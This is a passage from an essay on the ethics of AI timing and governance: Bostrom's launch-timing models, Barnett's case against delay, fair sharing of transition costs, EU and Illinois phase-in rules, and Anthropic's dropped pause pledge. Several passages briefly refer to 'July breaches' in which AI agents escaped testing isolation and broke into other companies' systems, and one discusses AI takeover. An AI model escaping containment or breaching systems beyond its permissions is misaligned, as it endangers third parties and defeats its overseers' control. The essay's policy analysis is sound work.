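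Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes low. Very slow progress also favours one, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits come between these extremes, when the risk starts high and falls slowly.

Bostrom then adds three complications. First, he discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, as someone who cares less about the distant future would. This usually favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of the centuries a launch might bring. Second, he supposes that life after the launch would be twice as good, which favours going sooner. Third, he allows for extra years being worth less the more of them a person already has. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Using a typical value from health economics, he assumes that doubling a person's (discounted) years makes them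 only about 1.7 times as valuable. The table gives the recommended waits if safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Model | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
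| Extra years worth less and less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Someone who thinks the risk is very high can therefore support a halt of more than a decade without giving any weight to future generations. But under these models, people should also launch at risks most of them would find appalling. In the last row, for any starting risk of 20 per cent or more, they launch when the chance of killing everyone is still about one in five.

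The model also overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom gives everyone a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives them an average of 40 more years. But only about 0.75 per cent of people die each year, because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. If we put the real rate into his first timing formula, the risk at which to launch falls from 19 per cent to about 6. A starting risk of 20 per cent then justifies a wait of roughly a decade, rather than his eight months. The difference is smaller when safety progress is fast. If the risk halves every year, the wait grows from 2.6 years to a little over four. Bostrom's reasoning may be sound, but his shortest waits depend heavily on a death rate more than three times the real one.

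### The pause Bostrom favours

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas), when they can study the real system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, and then more and more slowly. The best pause between building AGI and releasing it is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 per cent.

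If developers could also choose how quickly to reach AGI, hurrying would be best in many of the scenarios. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then proceed slowly. MIRI's draft treaty is nearly the reverse, since it would stop developers long before they reached AGI. Bostrom's advice also goes further than Amodei's argument for learning from real systems, because Amodei wants developers to slow down on the way to AGI.

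The advice relies on people being able to pause at the critical moment. A developer with a lead over its rivals could use that lead to work on safety. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leading developers are at most months apart, so the lead may be shorter than the pause his model recommends. A pause before release also doesn't protect against a system that escapes during testing, as in the July breaches.

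Another model adds safety tests. Nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, but a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. The best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Testing shortens the average wait in some scenarios, including one where it cuts the wait by about two years but slightly raises the risk. Verification can therefore help people who are dying now, provided, as Bostrom says, that decision-makers act on the results.

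He doesn't present any of this as a policy recommendation, because a badly designed pause could do harm. For example, a pause that came too early might make people less willing to accept a later one, and a pause with an exemption for national security might push the work into the military. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that continuing is safer, since a race is dangerous too.

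### Priority to the worse off

Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and many of them won't live long enough to benefit from a later one.

One could object that people who die at 85 have already had a full life, whereas a catastrophe would kill children who have barely begun theirs. Bostrom thinks this confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which a successful AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This shows that old people value their lives, but not that an 85-year-old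 has as strong a claim to another 50 years as a child has to her first 50. People who doubt that the two claims are equally strong can accept longer waits.

The argument about poverty depends on who would receive the treatments. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, although it is preventable and curable. If new cures spread in the same way, the poor would bear the full risk of a catastrophe while waiting longest for the benefits.

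### Counting future generations

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) used a very different standard and reached almost the opposite conclusion. It applied the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, no matter who enjoys it or when. If humanity survives, it might spread to other galaxies and last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would use up only 1 per cent of a billion-year future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. So Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, cutting the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point would justify a year's delay, whereas the calculation for people alive now required a cut of 0.75 points.

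On the total view, people need not wait for perfect safety, because other disasters could end humanity in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of launching AGI against those other risks and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept even more risk, which Binder found worrying.

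Both views have consequences that are hard to accept. On the total view, the 62 million people who die each year hardly count, because so many people might one day exist. On the person-affecting view, it would be no worse for humanity to end with the present generation than to continue, as long as the people now alive fared equally well. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything for a small chance of immortality, and we might never have been born.

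Most people probably hold a view in between. They think the end of humanity would be worse than eight billion deaths, but they wouldn't let everyone alive die to make a distant future slightly more likely. If extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths alone, a one-year delay is justified only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.08 percentage points. A halt that went on for decades without making AI safer would still fail that test.

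### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that the usual case for delay misuses the total view. He says supporters of delay argue that extinction would destroy an enormous future, that delaying AI makes extinction less likely, and that this reduction in risk outweighs any loss to people alive today. He thinks this argument works for an asteroid, which would leave nobody behind. But if AI systems killed everyone and took over, they might build a great civilisation of their own. Someone who wants as much well-being as possible, and doesn't mind who has it, has no obvious reason to prefer a human future to an AI one.

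Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. He agrees that human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but argues that if we want to avoid it for their sake, we should also count what they would lose by waiting. He thinks someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent has good reason, for their own sake, to want AI sooner, while someone who puts it above 50 per cent may reasonably want to delay.

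Critics reply that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case their civilisation would contain no well-being. Even conscious systems might care about things that make nobody's life go well. Barnett accepts that either claim could support delay, but says that people rarely offer evidence for them and that AI civilisation could just as easily turn out better than ours. This seems too even-handed. If an AI system killed eight billion people, that would be some evidence that it cared little about the well-being of others. And if we don't know whether AI systems would have lives worth living, we have a reason to find out before taking a step we can't reverse.

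Barnett answers that people may not use the extra time to make AI better in any impartial sense, and that enforcing a pause would require intrusive government powers. Another critic accepts the charge and says that he values human civilisation for its own sake. This view isn't utilitarian, but it is coherent, as is wanting one's own language to survive.

Barnett's argument also doesn't address other cases for delay, such as the argument from imposed risk, which does not depend on distant generations. His thresholds of 15 and 50 per cent concern the size of the risk and ignore how much a delay would reduce it. If the risk were 10 per cent, a one-year delay that cut it to 9 per cent would save more lives than were lost through the delay. Barnett also suggests that a ten-year pause could contribute to around a billion early deaths, but at present rates about 620 million people die in ten years,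 and the pause would lead to that many early deaths only if AI would otherwise have prevented all of them.

### Whether the cures need the most dangerous systems

Delay causes deaths only to the extent that the delayed systems would have saved people whom nothing else would save. A halt on superintelligence need not stop medical AI, and both the *Statement on Superintelligence* and MIRI's draft treaty leave room for it. If narrower systems could deliver half of the medical gains expected from superintelligence, the halt would cause half as many deaths.

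Bostrom says that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90 per cent without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a medical advance is, even though few other things would change his results as much. He doubts that systems short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach people all over the world. The same obstacles would slow a superintelligence, unless it could predict a drug's effects so well that doctors no longer needed the trials.

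Some gains may need more general systems. Ageing involves many processes at once, and a tool that predicts the shape of proteins can't run a research programme. Defenders of speed can therefore fairly count some deaths against a halt, but to count all 62 million a year they would have to show that only the most dangerous systems could prevent them.

### Whether failing to rescue is as bad as killing

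The break-even calculation counts a death from cancer during a delay and a death caused by an AI system as equal losses. Many people think the two differ morally. A developer whose system kills people has killed them, or at least helped to, whereas a developer who delays has only failed to save those who die in the meantime. If killing someone is ten times as bad as failing to save them, a year's delay needs to lower the risk by only about 0.08 points to break even.

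Defenders of speed have a good answer to the objection that delay merely fails to help people, at least where governments are concerned. A government that bans AI research stops other people from helping. If a man stopped an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head, we would say that he harmed the patient.

But the surgeon endangers only the patient, who has agreed to the operation. Suppose an ambulance can reach a dying man in time only by driving at full speed through a crowded market, and the police stop it. He dies because they stopped it, but most of us would think they acted rightly and didn't wrong him. They would wrong him if the market turned out to be empty and they still kept the road closed. Similarly, a delay wrongs the people who die waiting if the danger is too small to justify it, or if governments keep it going without using the time to make AI safer.

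### Accepting a risk for people who refuse it

Bostrom's patient chooses whether to have the operation, but nobody can launch a superintelligence for only those who want it. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the comparison ignores the patient's preferences and lets a social planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that one can work out how a choice would affect people's interests without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence, but it means the paper can't show that anyone has the right to go ahead.

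People's interests also differ too much for an average to represent them all. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in the next year, so she gains from a year's delay if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.07 percentage points. For an 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying, the risk would have to drop by nearly 5 points. If the delay would lower it by one point, he should prefer to launch now while she should prefer to wait, even if they agree on every fact and care only about themselves.

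A patient may take an experimental drug that has a one in five chance of killing him, but he may not impose it on a whole town, even if it would add more years of life than it took. The models can't represent this difference, because they count a one in five chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a fifth of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Few people would let a government kill that many so that the rest could live for centuries.

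The old and the ill can reply that the young are imposing something on them too, because if the launch waits until the young are satisfied, many old people will die of diseases that AI might have cured. This is the strongest part of the case against delay, and the argument from consent doesn't fully answer it, because either choice leaves some people to die without their agreement. The old have a claim to have their losses counted and to have a delay end as soon as it stops making AI safer. They don't have a right to an immediate launch, because it could also kill people who would have been content to wait.

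## The case for sharing the costs of the change fairly

A move to verified safe development could hurt others besides people waiting for cures. Outside audits cost money, which large developers can find more easily than small ones. A cap on computing power would put some people out of work, and a freeze on frontier training would keep most countries from gaining a frontier company for as long as the freeze lasted. Climate policy raises the same problem. Eisenberg (2019) observes in *Just Transitions* that the move to a low-carbon society will have winners and losers, and that this has led people to call for a "just transition".

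Applied to AI, this idea means that the change must not place its burdens on those who gained least from unsafe practice, even if the resulting regime is safe. While checks were weak, the companies and their investors took much of the profit and everybody shared the danger. If the public now has to pay for the checks, or stay exposed to the danger while the companies adjust, the same people lose twice. Someone can hold this view and favour a halt, pacing or speed, because it concerns who bears the burdens of the change rather than how fast it should go.

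Who gained and who didn't is less clear than this suggests. Hundreds of millions of people use AI models, many for free, and some have gained a great deal. But few users had any say in how much risk the developers took.

### Harm without a wrongdoer

A change can burden the wrong people even if nobody intends it. Himmelreich and Lim illustrate this in *AI and Structural Injustice* with an example from the philosopher Iris Marion Young. Sandy, a single mother, has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She can't afford anything near her job, so she finds a flat 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car. Then the new landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her children face homelessness. Everyone she dealt with may have been decent and obeyed the law. Young calls this structural injustice because rules, habits and physical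 surroundings explain Sandy's situation better than any one person's conduct.

The same could happen under a well-meant safety law. A regulator sets a reasonable audit fee, and the auditors, who are in short supply, reasonably take the largest clients first. A small company that makes diagnostic software for rural clinics then waits a year for its audit and runs out of money. The clinics lose the software, although nobody intended this.

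Himmelreich and Lim also describe hospital software that selected patients for extra care. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because its developers used past medical spending to measure illness, and hospitals spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill. A safety regime could similarly underestimate harm to people who can't afford lawyers if it measured harm by the claims that companies settle, since few of those claims would be theirs. Himmelreich and Lim think every organisation has some responsibility to address structural injustice from now on, even if it can't be blamed for causing it. This view is useful for assigning duties when blame is hard to establish, but it doesn't specify how much each organisation should do.

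In his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff wants people to ask of any AI technology who benefits, who gains power, who gets a hearing, and which business model is behind it. He argues that the actors that need aligning are mostly companies, and that aligning them means regulating them. He isn't interested in aligning AI systems with human values.

Mühlhoff's questions are much like those a critic in Mills's tradition would ask about a licence, and they are worth asking. But he goes too far in setting aside how the systems behave. The July breaches show that a company can want to keep its agents isolated and still fail, so even a perfectly regulated company would need to know how its models behave.

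Dividing the costs fairly may also require more than AI law. Erman and Furendal (2022), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that fairness concerns how societies distribute the benefits and burdens of transformative AI, as well as how AI systems treat individuals. They also think justice requires governance to extend into a range of basic institutions. If a training cap closes a data centre, for example, unemployment insurance may help its staff more than any clause in the cap.

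### Whether companies should see new rules coming

A developer that has spent billions on the assumption that it could go on approving its own models may also ask for compensation, or for an exemption for what it has already built. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, the law professor Kaplow (1986) gives reasons to refuse. He argues that uncertainty about what a government will do is in many respects like any other business uncertainty. Governments don't normally compensate a company when a rival invents something better, and he sees no general reason for them to do so when the law changes.

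His argument, as Adler summarises it in *Legal Transitions*, has two main parts. One is that relief weakens the incentive to prepare for a desirable change. Suppose a developer is building a research centre. Building in strong isolation for its AI agents now costs $30 million, adding it later costs $100 million, and there is an even chance that the law will soon require it. Without relief, waiting costs $50 million on average, so the developer builds in the isolation now. If it expects the government to exempt existing centres or pay for the alterations, waiting costs it nothing, so it leaves the isolation out. It may even hurry to finish the centre before the new law takes effect.

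Kaplow also argues that companies can insure themselves against the risk, so the government need not do it for them. Shareholders can also spread their risk by owning parts of many companies. Employees are much less able to protect themselves. A data-centre technician has one career and can't buy insurance against the decline of her trade. Kaplow's reasoning therefore counts more against relief for investors than against relief for workers, and he also considers how far fairness might justify departing from the most efficient policy.

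Shavell (2008), another economist of law, offers a limited defence of grandfathering. A company that already complies with an old rule must spend money to meet a new one, but the change prevents only the harm that its existing precautions did not. Suppose a developer has monitoring that prevents $80 million of harm, and a better system would cost $50 million and prevent $100 million. A new company with no monitoring should install the better system. The existing developer would pay the same $50 million to prevent only $20 million of additional harm, so it may be sensible to let it keep its current monitoring.

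The defence depends on the company having complied with a rule that did some good. Frontier developers have had few binding rules, and their voluntary controls did not prevent the July breaches. A developer with weak isolation has provided little protection that could count in its favour. A developer that carefully followed an earlier standard has a better case for an exemption if the regulator then adopted a slightly different one.

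### When a company may rely on the old rules

A company that is refused relief on economic grounds may argue that the government led it to expect the old rules to continue. Lawyers call an expectation that deserves protection a legitimate expectation. In *A Theory of Legitimate Expectations*, the philosopher Brown argues that legitimacy depends on whether the government agency in charge of the matter was responsible for creating the expectation. He rejects the views that an expectation is legitimate because it rests on law, because it is just or arose under just institutions, or because it concerns the lawful acts of a legitimate authority.

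Suppose a regulator has accepted a developer's own test reports for three years. If the regulator unintentionally led the developer to expect this to continue, it owes the developer a fair procedure, such as a hearing before the policy changes. If the regulator knew it would soon stop accepting the reports and said nothing while the developer spent $50 million on a test laboratory, the developer has a stronger claim, possibly to have its reports still accepted. If the regulator gave reasonable warning, the developer has no legitimate expectation, even if it kept hoping the policy would last. Brown thinks an agency that disappoints a legitimate expectation should normally compensate for the resulting losses.

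On Brown's account, a company's expectation can be legitimate even if what it expects is unjust. If a regulator had assured a developer that it could test hacking agents without isolating them, the regulator would owe the developer something. But Brown says only that agencies have a prima facie duty to meet such expectations, meaning one that stronger reasons can outweigh, and the safety of other people's computers is surely a stronger reason.

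Lazou (2023), in *Do Promises Towards Fossil Fuel Owners Matter?*, takes the stricter view that a promise creates an entitlement only if keeping it is compatible with justice, just as a promise to steal a wallet gives nobody a right to the theft. A state that wrongly causes a false expectation may owe people what they spent in reliance on it, but only a valid promise can entitle them to the benefits they hoped for, which are usually much larger. Without a valid promise, a developer might therefore be owed the cost of its test laboratory, but not the profits of the models it planned to test there.

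Brown's theory covers agencies that carry out policy. New AI duties would often come from a legislature, and Green (2020), in *Legal transitions without legitimate expectations*, thinks the idea of legitimate expectations is of little use there. According to Lazou, Green argues this because a legislature makes general rules for everyone and so has no tacit understanding with any particular citizen. Green adds that checking what each person really expected would be expensive and intrusive. Lazou isn't convinced, since legislatures and the people they regulate do respond to each other and may share a norm against sudden changes. But he reaches much the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that a law normally states what is permitted while it is in force and includes no promise that the permission will last.

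A licence can promise something for a fixed period. When the Biden administration cancelled the Keystone XL oil pipeline, the Canadian company behind it sought more than €14 billion from the United States. A tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 for lack of jurisdiction, but a government about to license AI developers should still consider the risk. Granting permission to train for ten years would give companies a claim that they don't have today. Short licences that expressly allow the regulator to tighten the conditions would avoid this.

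*The Weight of Legitimate Expectations in a Just Climate Transition* (2025) argues that legitimate expectations carry real moral weight, but that their justification may weaken over time, so that a change of circumstances can override them. A developer in 2023 had some reason to expect that it would go on judging its own tests, but it had much less reason after its own agents or a rival's had broken into other companies' systems.

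The answers so far mostly favour either keeping people as they were or leaving them to bear all their own losses. Green (2019), in *Who should get what when governments change the rules?*, rejects both extremes. He would weigh each person's well-being and what is fair to them, and either can count for or against relief. He would also give people the time and abilities they need to adapt. This approach fits AI better than a general right to exemption. A technician who loses her job could get retraining and an income while she looks for work, and an investor who loses money on an unsafe data centre might get nothing.

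### Developers that warned of the danger

Some companies would find it especially hard to say that regulation surprised them. Amodei has asked for binding rules, and the signatories of the White House accord accepted that legislation might make sense in time. A company whose leaders say such things knows that the rules may change, so it can't fairly claim later that it built its data centres expecting the rules to stay the same.

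On Brown's account, the company would have to show that an agency with authority over the matter had led it to expect no change. The company might say it relied on the administration's repeated rejection of sweeping legislation, but a president's opposition to a law is not a promise that Congress will never pass one, much less that the next president will veto it.

A developer can expect regulation without knowing which rule will come. It could prepare for years for outside testing and then face a cap on computing power, which its testing staff can't help it meet. That is a reason to give it time to comply with the details, but not to exempt it, since it knew that some costly rule was likely.

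Regulators also should not treat companies that gave warnings worse than those that kept quiet. If a company lost its claim to relief by speaking about danger, its lawyers would tell it not to speak. Regulators should ask what any well-informed developer could have foreseen. By late 2026, every frontier developer had read about the breaches and the proposals that followed them. A university group that adapts a small open model for translation had less reason to expect that a law on frontier AI would apply to it.

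### Who waits under three phase-in rules

Legislators often give existing products or companies more time to comply instead of exempting them outright. Three current rules of this kind distribute the risk very differently. Two are in the EU's AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The third is from Illinois.

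| Rule | Whom the delay protects | Who carries the risk meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 | Developers of the older models | People who use those models, and companies that build products on them without the full documentation |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 | Companies that make or use these systems | Job applicants, borrowers, patients and others whom the systems judge or treat |
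| The first audits under Illinois's SB 315 come in 2028 | The frontier developers that the law covers, and auditors who need time to prepare | Anyone whom a model harms before an audit could have found the fault |

The first delay is fairly easy to defend because companies replace frontier models so quickly that most of the exempt ones will matter little by 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify for the exemption. An old power station, by contrast, can run under an exemption for 40 years. The danger is that a developer could keep improving an exempt model without it ever counting as a new one.

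Postponing the high-risk duties is harder to justify. The technical standards were late, and it would have been unreasonable to punish companies for not meeting them before they were finished. But the people who carry the risk are often those with the least power to avoid it. A job applicant, for example, can't choose which software reads her application. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design, so a later start exempts more systems.

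The postponement also hurt companies that had paid to comply by August 2026, because their rivals got another 16 months. Fewer companies will prepare next time, which is the effect Kaplow warned about. The EU could have kept the original date for duties that didn't depend on the missing standards, such as keeping records, and delayed only the rest.

Illinois is waiting to require audits because few people yet know how to audit a frontier developer. This is a fair reason, but the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. If they can, they could share early findings with the state before the first compulsory audits. The public would have some protection in the meantime, and the auditors would learn which checks are practical.

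### The American drug review

The United States once held thousands of existing drugs to a new standard while leaving them on sale. A 1938 law required drug makers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster in Europe, Congress also required proof of effectiveness, including for drugs the FDA had already cleared. The makers of those drugs had two years to prepare. In 1966, the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence, and expert panels rated each claim the makers had made for their drugs.

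The panels finished within about three years. Acting on their findings took the FDA much longer, partly because manufacturers contested them. In 1972, a federal court ordered the agency to finish within four years, but it missed the deadline. By 1984, the review had covered 3,443 products. The FDA had found 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective, and 167 cases were still open.

Nearly a third of the drugs failed, and some stayed on sale for more than 20 years after Congress changed the standard. Patients paid for drugs that did nothing and may have gone without ones that would have helped. The manufacturers kept the income while they argued. Withdrawing every drug in 1962 would have been worse, because about two-thirds of them worked and some patients depended on them.

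The drug review supports testing existing products in order of danger and, as with interim rules for training, making permission to use them expire on a set date. This may be too lenient for AI, because the drugs had passed a safety review before they went on sale, and an AI model could do harm that an ineffective drug can't, such as breaking into computers. A regulator could leave low-risk models in use during a review but suspend the uses that would do the most harm if the model failed.

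### Workers, small developers and countries without frontier companies

The people who work on AI have gained very unequally from it. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in 2023 that workers in Kenya, employed by an OpenAI contractor for less than two dollars an hour, had read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help make ChatGPT less toxic. Verification could create more work of this kind, since somebody has to read what a model produces when testers try to get unsafe output from it. Workers like these have a strong claim to decent pay and psychological care, and a rule on outside testing could require both.

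Employees who would lose their jobs under a cap or a halt have a claim to help finding new ones. That claim is weaker for a highly paid researcher with shares in the company than for a cleaner at a data centre. Workers do not all want the same thing, however, and those whose jobs AI might replace could gain from slower progress. A union that represented them alongside the employees of AI companies and data centres would have difficulty deciding what a fair transition required.

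Small developers mostly object to fixed costs. A $2 million audit takes 20 per cent of annual revenue from a company that brings in $10 million, but only 0.01 per cent from one that brings in $20 billion. If small developers close, the large ones gain power that may long outlast the change. California's 2025 frontier law deals with this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

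Exempting small companies from safety audits is reasonable as long as only rich companies can build dangerous models. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, and a model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a company of 12 people built it. It would be safer to require audits based on what a system can do, and to help small companies pay for them. The money could come from a levy on the largest developers, who have gained most from the years without audits.

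A halt would keep countries without frontier companies as customers of the leading companies in the United States and China. MIRI's draft treaty would leave most of the control with the US and Chinese governments, at least at first, so other countries would share the danger if the treaty failed but have little say in how it worked.

These countries could ask for terms like those in two older treaties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. Many of the states without nuclear weapons think the nuclear powers have broken that promise. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten more years to comply. Richer countries later set up a fund to help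 them pay the costs of complying.

The ten-year grace period worked because each country's use of the chemicals did only a little damage. It would be a poor model for frontier AI, where one uncontrolled system could endanger everyone, so a latecomer has no good claim to its own period of unsafe development. It does have a claim to the other parts of the bargain, which would include a share of the inspectors' posts and votes, cheap access to models that have passed the tests, and money for uses such as medicine and farming.

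### Whether fairness would slow the change

Negotiating all of this could take a long time. Suppose a safety rule would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by a tenth of a percentage point for each year it was in force. Each month of bargaining over compensation would then lead to about 680,000 more deaths on average. The risk figure is invented, but the example shows why someone who fears a catastrophe may resent being asked to satisfy every union, start-up and government first. The people in the weakest position would die in the catastrophe too, so blocking a rule in their name might not help them. Large companies also have an interest in using small ones to argue for exemptions that would benefit large companies too.

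The objection holds for claims that can be met only by waiting, but most of the claims above can be met without delay. Paying the affected groups moves the cost to whoever funds the payments and lets the rule start on time, whereas exempting them would leave people exposed to the danger. Legislators could therefore pass the safety rule now and decide later how much each group receives.

The groups hurt by a safety rule would have reason to distrust an offer of compensation. In 1962, the US Congress promised help to workers who lost their jobs because of imports, but officials approved no worker's application until 1969. Once a safety rule is in force, its supporters no longer need the votes of those it hurts. For the offer to be credible, the law would have to create the compensation fund and the levy at the same time as the rule, start payments automatically, and leave only the amounts to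 be decided later.

If the costs could not be shared fairly, whether to impose a safety rule anyway would depend on the danger it addresses. A rule against running AI agents without isolation should not wait for a compensation scheme, because the harm it prevents falls on people who never agreed to it. A minor reporting duty that would bankrupt small developers can wait until there is money to help them comply.

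## What a developer owes when its rivals do not comply

Suppose every frontier developer ought to hold back each new model until outsiders have accepted its safety case, but two of the six developers refuse. The other four have to decide whether they still owe the delay, which will now put them at a greater disadvantage and protect the public less. Philosophers who write about partial compliance disagree about whether people in this position should do their fair share regardless, do extra to make up for the others, or do whatever leads to the least harm.

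### Fair shares, extra shares and least harm

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that people owe their fair share and no more, even when others don't contribute. If ten people could prevent a famine by giving £100 each and five refuse, he thinks the other five still owe £100 each, but not £200, because it would be unfair to make them pay the others' shares too.

Murphy's principle limits how much people must give up, but within that limit they should do whatever helps most. Suppose the delay would have cost a developer $500 million if everyone had complied. If delaying alone would achieve little, the developer may still owe $500 million worth of other help, such as safety research that it gives to its rivals.

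Simon Caney starts from the potential victims of climate change. In *Two Kinds of Climate Justice* (2014), he separates the question of how to share the burden from the question of how to prevent the harm. When some countries refuse to cut their emissions, the people who would be flooded still need protection, which is a reason for other countries to do more. Caney also thinks that those with enough power have a duty to get others to comply. *Climate Change and Non-Ideal Theory* (2016) compares several possible responses to noncompliance.

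Making up for others' failure to comply is harder in AI than in climate policy. A country can offset its neighbour's emissions by cutting its own further, because only total emissions matter to the climate, but a developer can't offset a rival's dangerous model by making its own extra safe. It would mostly have to influence its rivals instead, for example by publishing its safety methods, helping to pay for inspections, or campaigning for a law that binds everyone.

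A consequentialist would ignore each developer's fair share of the burden and choose the course that leads to the least harm. That could mean stopping alone, carrying on, or even trying to lead the race. The choice depends on predictions, and the company making them often stands to profit from one of the options.

Murphy's principle is about helping people, whereas the argument from imposed risk is about not endangering them. Rivals' misconduct doesn't by itself release a developer from a duty not to endanger the public, just as sober drivers may not start drinking because most others on the road are drunk. It matters only if stopping would leave the public in more danger, or if the developer needs to protect itself. Thomas Hobbes thought that nobody has to keep rules that others ignore if doing so would only make him "a prey to others". That excuse is reasonable for a person whose life is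 at stake, and perhaps for a state, but much less so for a company that stands to lose customers.

### The replacement argument

Careful developers often defend staying in the race by saying that somebody worse would take their place. Bernard Williams described a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously. The argument for accepting has a factual premise, that refusing would make things worse, and a moral premise, that George may take the job if this is so.

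The factual premise is harder to establish for AI. Somebody else will take George's job if he declines it, but a frontier developer that closes may not be replaced. Suppose a careful developer adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and three careless rivals add three points each, for a total of roughly ten. If the careful developer closes and its rivals don't change, the total falls to nine. The public is worse off only if the closure leads the rivals to add more than one extra point between them. That might happen if they hired its staff and bought its chips, or if they became less careful without its example.

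Anthropic relies heavily on setting an example for its rivals, a strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic thereby draws others into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

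The spread of frameworks is some evidence for Amodei's view, but rivals give up little by copying a voluntary framework. The evidence would be stronger if they had copied something that required a large sacrifice. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals, so we don't know whether that effect is larger than its influence on their safety practices.

Every developer can use this argument. OpenAI's founders acted partly out of worry about Google's lead in AI, and the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic wanted to put more emphasis on safety. Only one company can be the most careful, but they will all stay in the race if each believes that it is.

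Even if the factual premise is true, the moral one may be false. Stealing a car is still theft, even if the thief knows that someone else would otherwise steal it by morning. Williams thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that comparing outcomes leaves this out. But it would be hard to admire George if he refused to take part and thousands died as a result.

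A developer may be justified in staying in the race if its presence makes the public safer. Because it imposes a risk on other people, it should have to show that its presence has this effect, and it should act like a company that wants the race to end. A company that cites its rivals' carelessness while lobbying against rules that would bind them has a much weaker excuse.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

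Anthropic's original pledge to pause applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which made it close to a promise to do its share whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that pledge. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. It said this situation hadn't arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

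Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial took so much time that stronger models were available before it finished.
- **Governments had moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them to act, but politicians were giving more weight to competitiveness and growth.
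- **One company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards.** Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The tests are ambiguous, which is a good reason to redesign the thresholds but not to drop the pause. It is strange to drop the pause because some safeguards are impossible, since the pledge was meant for exactly the case where Anthropic couldn't make a model safe enough. Anthropic could have kept the pledge on paper by defining the safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, and it deserves some credit for not doing so. That leaves the argument about competitors, which GovAI also identifies as the main justification.

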